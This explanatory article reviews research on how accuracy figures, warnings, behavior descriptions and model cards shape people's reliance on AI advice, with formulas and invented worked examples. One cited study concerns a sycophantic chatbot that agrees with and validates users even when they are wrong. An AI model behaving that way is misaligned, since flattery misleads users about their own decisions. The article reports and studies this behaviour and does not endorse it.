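# Written descriptions of AI behavior and limitations, and their measured effect on user reliance

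## What written descriptions of AI behavior are and how reliance is measured

Written descriptions of AI behavior are texts in which a developer, an employer or a researcher tells users how an AI system performs and where it goes wrong. Examples include the line "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot's text box, an accuracy figure on the start screen of a medical tool, and the long documents that AI companies publish alongside new models. These texts are meant to help people decide when to accept an AI's answer and when to override it by giving a different one. Researchers test whether they work by asking people to make decisions with an AI's advice and one of these texts in view, then counting how often people accept or override the advice.

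### Five kinds of statement

A moderator at a hotel-booking site might have to decide whether a real guest wrote a gushing review with four exclamation marks. An AI tool has labeled the review "truthful", but the moderator suspects it is fake and has one written statement about the tool to help decide. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gave online workers much the same task. The table shows five versions of the statement. The behavior description uses the paper's wording, and the other four are invented for this example.

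| Kind of statement | Wording | What the moderator learns about this review |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy figure | "This AI is 90% accurate." | The tool is usually right, on reviews in general |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes." | Nothing beyond the possibility of an error |
| Targeted warning | "This AI tends to take enthusiastic reviews at face value." | The label deserves doubt, though how much is unclear |
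| Behavior description | "The model is 20% accurate for this type of instance." | The label is probably wrong |
| Model card extract | "Tested on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Accuracy: 90% overall, 20% on reviews with more than three exclamation marks." | The label is probably wrong, provided the moderator finds the line and counts the exclamation marks |

An overall figure gives the AI's stated accuracy, which is the share of its outputs that users are told are correct. This can differ from the observed accuracy, the share that users see is correct while they work. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 22 of the 30 items each participant labeled, or 73%.

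A general warning doesn't specify where the errors are. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested one that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A targeted warning names a particular fault or risk. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one saying that a chatbot "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong".

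A behavior description reports how the AI performs on a named kind of case. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that "incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time". People can use such a figure to correct the AI's output. If there are only two possible labels and the AI is right 20% of the time on some kind of review, a moderator who always reversed its label on those reviews would be right 80% of the time.

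A model card is a structured document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Its inventors designed it mainly for developers and other specialists. A system card is a longer report on tests, risks and safeguards that an AI company publishes with a major model. Either may contain the sentence the moderator needs, among many irrelevant ones.

Explanations are one of two other aids that often appear alongside these statements. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish explanations of why an AI produced one output from descriptions of what it tends to produce across many. For example, the hotel-review tool might highlight the words that pushed it toward "truthful", as it did in an experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Explanations can also backfire. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI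 Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of lending decisions with 121 people. People shown the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each option tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong.

A confidence score is a number attached to one output, such as "truthful, 62%". A behavior description can look the same, since it may also appear as a percentage beside a single review. The percentage in a behavior description comes from testing the AI on a group of cases and counting the errors, so every review in the group gets the same figure. The model computes a confidence score separately for each review, and the score can be high even when the output is wrong.

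### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's output, above all whether they adopt it as their own answer. Trust is an attitude toward the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a bank client may distrust an advisor and still conclude that the advice is the best option on offer, or may trust the advisor in general and turn down one particular suggestion. Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*).

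*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behavior, so questionnaires alone would predict people's decisions rather poorly.

Trust in an AI can also change without a change in the AI's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot. A warning about flattery lowered trust and made the chatbot seem less objective, but did not reliably change how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

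Reliance can also change while reported trust stays about the same. When Schemmer and colleagues added highlighted words to the AI's advice, the share of helpful advice that people followed rose from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. In a bird-identification task run by Cabrera and colleagues, participants who read behavior descriptions caught errors about woodpeckers that others accepted, yet the two groups rated their trust in the AI about the same. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in trust.

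A study that reports only trust ratings cannot show whether a written description of an AI works, because it does not measure over-reliance (following AI advice that is wrong or does not improve one's own answer) or under-reliance (rejecting advice that would have improved it). Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its advice is better than one's own answer and overriding it when it is not.

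### The two-stage design

To count any of these, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered without the AI. In most experiments, participants therefore answer each question twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice, which appears with or without the statement under test. They can keep their first answer or switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found a design of this kind in 20 of them.

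Reliance can be measured only when a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. If a moderator and an AI tool both call a review fake, and the moderator's final answer is "fake", nobody can tell whether the moderator relied on the tool. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them, the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. On a two-option question, this means they agree, so these four are excluded. Of the other four, two are good outcomes (switching to right advice, resisting wrong advice) and two are bad (resisting right advice, switching to wrong advice).

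The two-stage design, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, differs from many real jobs, where the advice arrives with the task and people never form their own answer first. Schoeffer and colleagues also raise the risk that people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. Bo and colleagues defend the design because paid participants with no stake in a question may otherwise copy the AI out of indifference, but they concede that answering first can itself make people more careful. Over-reliance could well be higher in everyday use, where many people read the AI's answer before thinking about the question, than these experiments suggest. Comparisons between groups within one experiment are less affected, since everyone in it answered first.

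### The measures

Call advice helpful if adopting it would improve the person's answer, and unhelpful if it would make the answer worse or no better. Bo and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, then compute three numbers:

- Relative AI reliance = helpful advice followed ÷ all helpful advice
- Relative self-reliance = unhelpful advice rejected ÷ all unhelpful advice
- Appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

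The ratio divides the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. Above 1, they follow helpful advice more often, and below 1, they follow unhelpful advice more often.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people answered difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Those who saw the AI's advice with no warning had a relative AI reliance of 0.66 and a relative self-reliance of 0.44, meaning they followed helpful advice 66% of the time and unhelpful advice 56% of the time, a ratio of 1.17.

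The definitions vary a little between studies. On a question with five options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, because the advice did not help. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which one of the two was right. The field also has not agreed on which measures to report. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance.

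Numerical answers call for a different measure, because people can move part of the way toward the advice. Weight of advice is the distance moved as a share of the distance available:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose somebody guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, the AI suggests 500, and the person settles on 400. The person moved 100 of the 200 chickpeas toward the AI's suggestion, so the weight of advice is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. Zero means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it entirely. The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the person, not whether it helped. One jar in Bo and colleagues' experiment held 403 chickpeas. For that jar, an answer of 400 would have been nearly correct, while adopting the AI's 500 would have left the person almost as far off as their first guess.

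A researcher sorting such answers into "relied" and "did not rely" must also pick a cutoff, which greatly affects the measured rate of reliance. In the same set of answers, 80% of trials counted as reliance if any movement toward the AI's number was enough, 61% if people had to move more than halfway, and 33% if they had to adopt the number almost exactly.

### An invented example

In this invented example, three groups of people each face 100 disagreements with an AI. In 50 of them the AI is right and the person's first answer is wrong, and in the other 50 the reverse is true. One group reads no statement about the AI, another reads a blunt general warning, and the third reads a useful description of the cases the AI gets wrong. A correct reliance decision means following the AI when it is right or overriding it when it is wrong.

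| | No statement | Blunt warning | Useful description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 50) | 35 | 28 | 35 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 50) | 30 | 23 | 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.22 | 2.33 |
| Correct reliance decisions (of 100) | 55 | 55 | 70 |

A drop in over-reliance does not by itself show a benefit. With the blunt warning, over-reliance fell from 30 cases to 23 (second row), but people also turned down seven pieces of correct advice that they would otherwise have taken, and the total stayed at 55.

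The ratio doesn't show that the warning helped either. It rose from 1.17 (0.70/0.60) to 1.22 (0.56/0.46), but decisions got no better. When people follow less advice of both kinds, the denominator can shrink proportionally faster than the numerator. In an extreme case, people who followed 5 pieces of right advice and 1 piece of wrong advice would have a ratio of 5 (0.10/0.02) but would make 54 correct decisions, one fewer than the group with no statement. Reports of the ratio therefore need to include both rates.

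With the useful description, people followed as much right advice as before but half as much wrong advice. Their ratio of right to wrong advice followed was 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and they made 70 correct decisions.

### General caution and better discrimination

The blunt warning made people more cautious about everything, while the useful description made them better at telling right advice from wrong. Counting how often people follow the AI does not show this difference, because the warned group followed it 51 times and the group with the description 50 times. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish the quantity of reliance from its quality. In their example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it on 7 of the 10. Depending on which 7 the person follows, 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the final decisions are correct.

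Final accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how people rely on AI. Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two aids that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first reduces how often people follow the AI from 50% to 30%. All the advice they follow is right, but they also override a good deal of right advice. The second increases how often they follow it from 50% to 90%, and they are wrong every time they override it.

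Signal detection theory, a framework for how people tell a signal from noise, gives each effect its own number. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), following right advice is a "hit" and following wrong advice a "false alarm". Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of advice apart, and the criterion, written c, measures their general leaning toward acceptance or rejection:

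d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to discriminate. c is negative when users tend to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it.

In the invented example, d′ is 0.27 with no statement, 0.25 with the blunt warning and 1.05 with the useful description. The criterion is −0.39 with no statement, −0.03 with the warning and 0 with the description. So the warning removed almost all of people's bias toward accepting advice but did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that measures of accuracy and agreement can hide this kind of shift in how much evidence people require.

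Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar division by another route in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, and they criticize the usual scoring. If the AI is right nine times out of ten in some kind of disagreement, following it is sensible, yet the usual scoring counts that choice as over-reliance one time in ten. They prefer to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes full use of the information in each case. Some of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Their criticism is fair for single decisions, but it matters less for comparing statements, so long as every group faces the same mix of advice.

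Discrimination also requires that the AI's errors follow a pattern a person can recognize. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without such a pattern, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it performs better than the person on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. A description of the AI's weak spots can therefore help only when its errors follow such a pattern.

Whether caution on its own helps or hurts depends on whether the person or the AI is right more often. The invented example does not show this, because the AI was right in exactly half of the disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* calculates final accuracy by adding the cases in which both are right, those in which the person rightly resists the AI's advice, and those in which the person rightly switches to it. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 80% of the time, the person alone is right 60%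 of the time, and their errors are independent. At the invented rates of following advice, the person's final accuracy is 75.2% with no statement and 72.4% with the blunt warning. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same warning raises final accuracy from 69.2% to 72.0%.

With the stronger AI, a person given the useful description scores 78.8%. This is higher than the other two groups' scores but slightly below the 80% the person would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

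## What must happen before a stated limitation improves a decision

Telling people about an AI's limitations is supposed to lead them to better answers. That happens only if five things are true:

1. The user notices the statement.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user recognizes that the present case falls under it.
4. The user can find a better answer than the AI's.
5. The user acts on it, by giving that answer instead.

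If one of these premises fails, the statement either changes nothing or makes people warier but no more accurate. Even if each premise held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Researchers who study safety warnings have long used a similar chain. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, trace a warning from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behavior, and argue that any stage can be a bottleneck. Their model has no clear counterpart to premises 3 and 4, perhaps because workplace warnings seldom need them. A pesticide label applies to everyone who opens the drum and has room for the remedy (wear gloves), whereas a statement about an AI usually applies to only some outputs and rarely contains the right answer.

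### How each premise can fail

People often skip text that appears beside an AI's answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had online participants predict which university students would drop out, using an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the people who got that far did not follow it. They concede that they hid it too well, and it came on the easiest question, where everyone already agreed with the AI. The timings are stronger evidence. In 44.8% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and they took only a little over half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. A caveat placed in the explanation would therefore get the least attention when the AI agreed with the person, even if both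 were wrong.

Asking people afterwards whether they saw a statement probably overestimates how many noticed it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 79.1% of participants in an experiment on political persuasion correctly recalled a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent. But 29.5% of the control group, who saw no label, recalled one identifying the chatbot as AI. If people who missed the notice about intent falsely recalled it at the same rate, about 70% actually noticed it.

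Someone who notices a number may still misunderstand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight American chatbot users mock-ups of medical answers, some with a confidence figure of 85% or 30%. Some participants read the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The sample was tiny and these were confidence scores for single outputs, but a behavior description also puts a bare percentage next to an answer, and readers could misunderstand it in the same way. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-text detectors. A reading of "98% AI-generated" might be the probability that an essay is AI-generated, an estimate of the fraction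 of its sentences that look machine-written, or its rank against a reference collection.

Plain accuracy figures seem easier to understand. *EUCA* (2021), an interview study of what users want explained, reports that almost all participants understood an accuracy or error rate, while many struggled with a margin of error. Professional training in the task doesn't guarantee understanding. Clinicians in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the AUC, a standard summary of how well a model separates two classes of patient, needed more context to mean much clinically.

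The third premise fails most simply when the statement gives the user nothing to match against the case. A participant in *EUCA*, thinking about a self-driving car, called model-wide performance "too general" and wanted to know why the car was slowing down at that moment. A more specific statement can also fail if it sorts cases by something the user can't see. Suppose a scan-reading AI comes with the warning "misses 40% of early-stage tumors". When the AI marks a scan clear, the radiologist can't tell whether the warning applies, because they don't yet know whether the patient has an early-stage tumor. "Misses more tumors in dense tissue" would be more useful, since the radiologist can see whether the tissue is dense.

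Some readers also assume that a stated limitation doesn't apply to them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 American adults either the warning "AI can make mistakes" or a set of cards describing particular risks of chatbots, each with an example conversation about health. One person who read the cards wasn't worried for themselves but did "have concern for others". Another thought the example answers were worse than the ones they usually got, and guessed that the difference came from paying $20 a month for ChatGPT.

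A user who rightly doubts an answer still has to find another one. Many of the people who read the cards wrote that they should verify important information, but Zhou and colleagues noticed that they rarely said what they would verify or how. Average trust was 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the general warning, but confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot was about the same (3.85 and 3.97). Only people who had done well on a short quiz about AI became more confident. Lower trust evidently didn't leave most people feeling that they knew what to do, though the experiment did not test whether anybody's decisions improved, and confidence is a poor substitute for that.

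The last premise can fail even when a better answer is available, if the user wants something other than what the warning addresses. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers could edit an AI's version of a paragraph and then choose between it and their own. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", before editing and again before choosing. Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. No version of the pop-up reliably changed either figure. Writers may have acknowledged the warning without reading it, but it applied to the paragraph on the screen, and they could have chosen their own paragraph instead. Perhaps they liked the AI's prose enough to accept the distortion.

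The risk cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions by about 0.3 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect when the purpose was emotional companionship, perhaps because factual accuracy matters less there.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

When a statement has no effect on people's final answers, any of the five premises could have failed, and the remedy depends on which one did. If nobody saw the statement, the designer should move it to a more prominent position. If people saw it but had no way to check the AI's answer, moving it would only worry them more.

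Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, offer a way to separate these failures. Their review covers research on how people handle hallucinations, meaning plausible output that is false or unfaithful to its source. They distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance:

- Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking.
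- Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources. A person can attempt it and still miss the error.
- Reliance, in their usage, is whether the response affects the user's decision.

Suppose a traveler asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. Doubting the answer is skepticism. Opening the fare rules is attempted verification, which succeeds only if the traveler finds the clause that rules out refunds. Buying the ticket because of the chatbot's answer is reliance. Any of these can occur without the others. The traveler might doubt the answer but buy anyway because the fare is about to expire, or might, without checking the rules, decide not to buy.

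Most studies examine only the final decision. The review classifies 18 studies by what they examined, listing reliance for all 18, verification for six and skepticism for two. Ten examined reliance alone. The counts for verification and skepticism are somewhat high. The review credits Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with examining verification, but it recorded which labels people chose, not whether they checked anything. Blanchard and colleagues themselves note that researchers often infer skepticism from a change in reliance.

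Measuring only reliance can mislead researchers about how people responded to a warning. The review cites an experiment in which warning people about AI as a source made them more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated. A researcher who measured only reliance would have concluded that people had not noticed the warning. Reliance might also drop because people rejected the answer on a hunch, without ever looking for the error.

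Records of what people do while they work could fill part of the gap. Another study in the review logged 77 people using a chatbot that researchers had seeded with misinformation. Those who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and start without reading the task properly, while the others read more closely.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Premise 4 has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a user faces *n* cases of some kind. The AI is right on a share *a* of them, and the user's own answers would be right on a share *h*. Accepting every AI answer gives *n* × *a* correct answers, and overriding every one gives *n* × *h*. The gain from overriding is therefore:

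Gain = *n* × (*h* − *a*)

The gain is negative whenever the AI is more accurate than the user, even if the AI makes many errors. The user's accuracy *h* is the accuracy of whatever answer replaces the AI's, including one the user looks up or gets from a colleague, so successful verification raises *h*.

This example uses accuracy figures from Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. An AI gets 22 of 30 cases right (73%). It does well on 20 ordinary cases and badly on two groups of five. If there are only two possible answers, a user can override the AI by choosing the other answer.

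| Group | Cases | AI right | Right if the user reverses the AI | Gain from reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 20 | 19 | 1 | −18 |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 | 4 | +3 |

A user who knows only the overall accuracy of 73%, and has no clue which answers are wrong, can't do better than accept them all and get 22 right. If the user reversed eight answers at random to match the known number of errors, the expected score would fall to about 18, because most of the reversals would make right answers wrong.

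A user who knows the accuracy in each group can reverse the AI's answers in both weak groups and accept the rest, without knowing anything about the subject. That adds four correct answers, bringing the total to 26 out of 30 (87%). But the choice of cases matters, as in Schoeffer and colleagues' example. Reversing ten of the ordinary answers instead could cut the score to 12.

When a question has many possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer doesn't tell the user which one is right. The AI is right on three of the ten weak cases, so overriding it on all ten helps only if the user would get more than 30% of them right. With ten options per case, a user who ruled out the AI's answer and picked at random from the other nine would be right about 8% of the time, and would lose about two correct answers across the ten cases. Separate accuracy figures for the two groups let the user decide for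 each group. The AI is right 40% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, so a user who would get 35% right in both should override it only in the second.

A well-chosen description can sometimes reduce a choice among many labels to a choice between two. One description in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment read "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". If nearly all the errors are swaps between two named kinds of bird, a user who rejects one label can guess that the other is probably right.

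Group figures also help people who have time to check only some of the answers. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study wanted to know "how much research I should put in myself". In the 30-case example, checking ten answers at random would find fewer than three of the eight errors on average, while checking the ten weak cases would find seven.

### Where a statement should help most

The formula gives the value of overriding a whole group, but a statement deserves credit only for the overriding that wouldn't have happened without it. Let *u* be the share of the group that users override without the statement, and *s* the share they override with it. If they are no more likely to override the AI's wrong answers than its right ones within the group, then:

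Gain from the statement = *n* × (*s* − *u*) × (*h* − *a*)

A user working alone might get nine of the ten weak cases and 12 of the 20 ordinary ones right, for a score of 21. The same user would score 22 by always accepting the AI's answers and 28 by overriding them only on the weak cases. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, those six extra correct answers are the most this user could gain by choosing between their own answers and the AI's for each group of cases. A description that raises the override rate on the weak cases from 10% to 90% adds 4.8 correct answers. If the user was already overriding 80% of them, a description that raises the rate to 90% adds only 0.6.

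A general warning that raises the override rate by ten percentage points in all cases helps this user even less. The user gets 0.6 more answers right on the weak cases but 0.7 fewer on the ordinary ones, a net loss of 0.1.

A statement should therefore help most when users can recognize the weak group, when the AI is much worse there than they are, and when they wouldn't have noticed the errors unaided. Software can recognize the group for them. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the description appeared only on cases in a weak group, so participants never had to work out whether it applied. Users are unlikely to know the weak groups already. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even experts in a field may struggle to identify where an AI performs poorly.

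The last two conditions are hard to meet together, since people who are good at a task tend to spot errors in it. In the same experiment, participants labeling satellite images were about 90% accurate without any AI and caught its mistakes without being told about them, so the descriptions had little to add. The descriptions had more room to help with the woodpecker errors, and they did help people catch them, because people could tell the species apart when they worked alone. The arithmetic explains the fake-review task less well. The task had only two options, and reversing the AI's answer would have improved accuracy in both weak groups, yet participants who read the accuracy figures did not do significantly better on those reviews. The researchers suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but still weren't sure whether to override it.

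## Statements of an AI's overall accuracy

A single percentage, such as "This AI is 90% accurate", cannot show users which answers to override. At most it can help them decide whose answer to prefer in general when they and the AI disagree, and for that they also need some idea of their own accuracy. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right with probability *a* and the user with probability *h*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

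Chance that the AI is right = *a* × (1 − *h*) ÷ [*a* × (1 − *h*) + *h* × (1 − *a*)]

An AI that is 90% accurate is right in 86% of its disagreements with a user who is right 60% of the time when working alone. That share falls to 69% if the user is right 80% of the time, and to 32% if the user is right 95% of the time. Telling users the AI's true accuracy should therefore make novices rely on it more and leave experts' reliance unchanged.

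### Before people have seen the AI work

Much of the evidence on accuracy figures comes from experiments published between 2019 and 2023, using models that each made one narrow kind of prediction. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed-dating events. For each event, a worker read about a participant and their date, including how the participant had rated the date on qualities such as sincerity and fun. The worker predicted whether the participant would want to see the date again, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

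The researchers randomly divided the 1,994 participants in the first experiment into groups. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier speed daters, and saw a reminder of the figure with every prediction. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 cases held out from training. All four models made identical predictions on the 40 events in the experiment, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure alone.

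On the first 20 events, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60% or 70%, or had read no figure. Within each group, the exact figure made almost no difference. The effect was modest. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarize the results by saying that final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time with no stated figure and about 80% with a figure of 90% or 95%.

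Some participants received a flat $1.50, while others could also earn $0.10 for each correct final answer, up to $4 more. The bonus had no detectable effect on reliance or self-reported trust, so indifference probably doesn't explain the modest response to the accuracy figure. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were still much lower than in a medical or legal decision.

Following a model more often helps only if the model is accurate enough. In a second experiment, 757 people read that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate, but its predictions on the first 20 events were actually right either 55% or 100% of the time. Before receiving any feedback, people who had read the higher figure followed the model more often at both levels of actual accuracy.

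*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 1,224 people and the same dating task. Among participants whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 events, a claimed accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the rate of switching to the model's answer by 5.5 percentage points. Participants' own first answers on those events were 53.6% accurate. By the formula above, the model would have been right in about 51% of disagreements, so the extra switching would have barely improved accuracy. For participants whose model was right 95% of the time, siding with it would have been correct in about 94% of disagreements.

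### After people have seen results

Halfway through each experiment, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's accuracy on the first 20 events. In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, the model always scored 80%. The stated accuracy still affected people's behavior on the remaining events, but much less than before. The table gives η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants that the stated accuracy accounted for.

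| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final answers that matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Share of disagreements in which people switched to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust, on a ten-point scale | 4.9% | 0.8% |

In the second experiment, participants who saw the model score 100% still followed it more if they had read that it was 90% accurate than if they had read that it was 60% accurate. Among those who saw it score 55%, this difference was no longer detectable.

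A third experiment, with 1,042 people, directly tested the effect of observed accuracy. Participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first half. In the second half, everyone received identical predictions. People who had seen a higher score followed and trusted the model more, whichever claim they had read. The claim also had some effect, even among people who had seen the model score 55%. This seems to conflict with the second experiment, but the two claims were further apart this time (50% and 90%, rather than 60% and 90%), which may have made the effect easier to detect.

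Rechkemmer and Yin compared both kinds of accuracy with a third piece of information, a confidence score for each prediction. The scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 in some groups and from 0.8 to 1 in others. The table shows the effects after feedback as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

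| Measure | Stated accuracy (90% vs. 60%) | Observed accuracy (95% vs. 55%) | Confidence (high vs. low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction was right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Final answers matching the model's | 0.15 | 0.35 | None detected |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | None detected |
| Self-reported trust | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 | None detected |

Observed accuracy had about four times the effect of stated accuracy on switching. The comparison slightly favors observed accuracy, because the two observed scores were 40 points apart and the two stated scores only 30. A high stated accuracy mattered mainly to people who had seen the model do well.

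The confidence scores changed what people believed about individual predictions but did not reliably change what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own guess. They also suspect that participants partly echoed the score, because the question about belief used the same 0-to-1 scale. Each participant saw only low scores or only high ones, so comparing the groups does not show whether people use confidence to tell one prediction from another, which is the main reason to display it.

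People were partly right to let 20 cases outweigh the claim. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% hardly contradicts the claim. It will get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so people who saw a score of 55% had good reason to stop believing the claim. But people who saw 80% probably discounted it too heavily, if the test cases resembled their own. The claim was based on 500 cases and the feedback on 20, and pooling the two gives 466 right out of 520, or just under 90%. However, participants had read only that the test set was "large", and they could not check whether its cases resembled their own.

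People also seem to have used the feedback to make the comparison that the formula calls for. In the first experiment, all ten groups followed the model more after the feedback than before it, including those who had read 95% and then saw 80%. Disappointment alone would have made them follow it less. Yin and colleagues think it more likely that people compared the model's score with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten it. The exception was people who had read 90% and then saw 55%, who did not clearly rely on the model more even when they had scored below 55% themselves. This analysis was exploratory, but it led the researchers to suggest that people try the task themselves first, so that they learn how good they are at it.

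People can learn from experience how much to rely on an AI, even without a summary screen. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), people drilled for imaginary oil on a map where an AI suggested locations, and they saw the yield of each drill immediately. They stayed closer to the suggestions when these were more accurate, but their survey answers about accepting the system tracked its accuracy less well.

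Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often slow or missing. A lender learns years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) make this point in *Misplaced Trust* to defend studying stated information on its own, since it may be all users have.

### Explaining the figure

People may respond weakly to an accuracy percentage because they have trouble picturing what it means. In a test of this idea by He and colleagues, 281 people each decided ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the figure and was told that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid.

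Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the AI, the shares of right and wrong advice they followed, or their trust in it. Final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure, and 48% with a comparison, a significant drop. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%.

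People who knew the subject of their comparison well felt they understood the system better, rating their understanding 3.3 to 3.4 on average on a five-point scale, against 2.9 to 3.0 among those who knew it least. He et al. did not test whether their actual understanding was better, and familiarity made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

Some comparisons had unwanted associations. One participant said the weather forecast was wrong most of the time, so the comparison made them doubt the AI. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three comparisons. They were far less familiar with French trains than with weather forecasts (1.7 against 5.1 on a six-point scale), but they relied on the AI about equally with each comparison. The follow-up had no group without a comparison, so it cannot confirm that comparisons lower accuracy.

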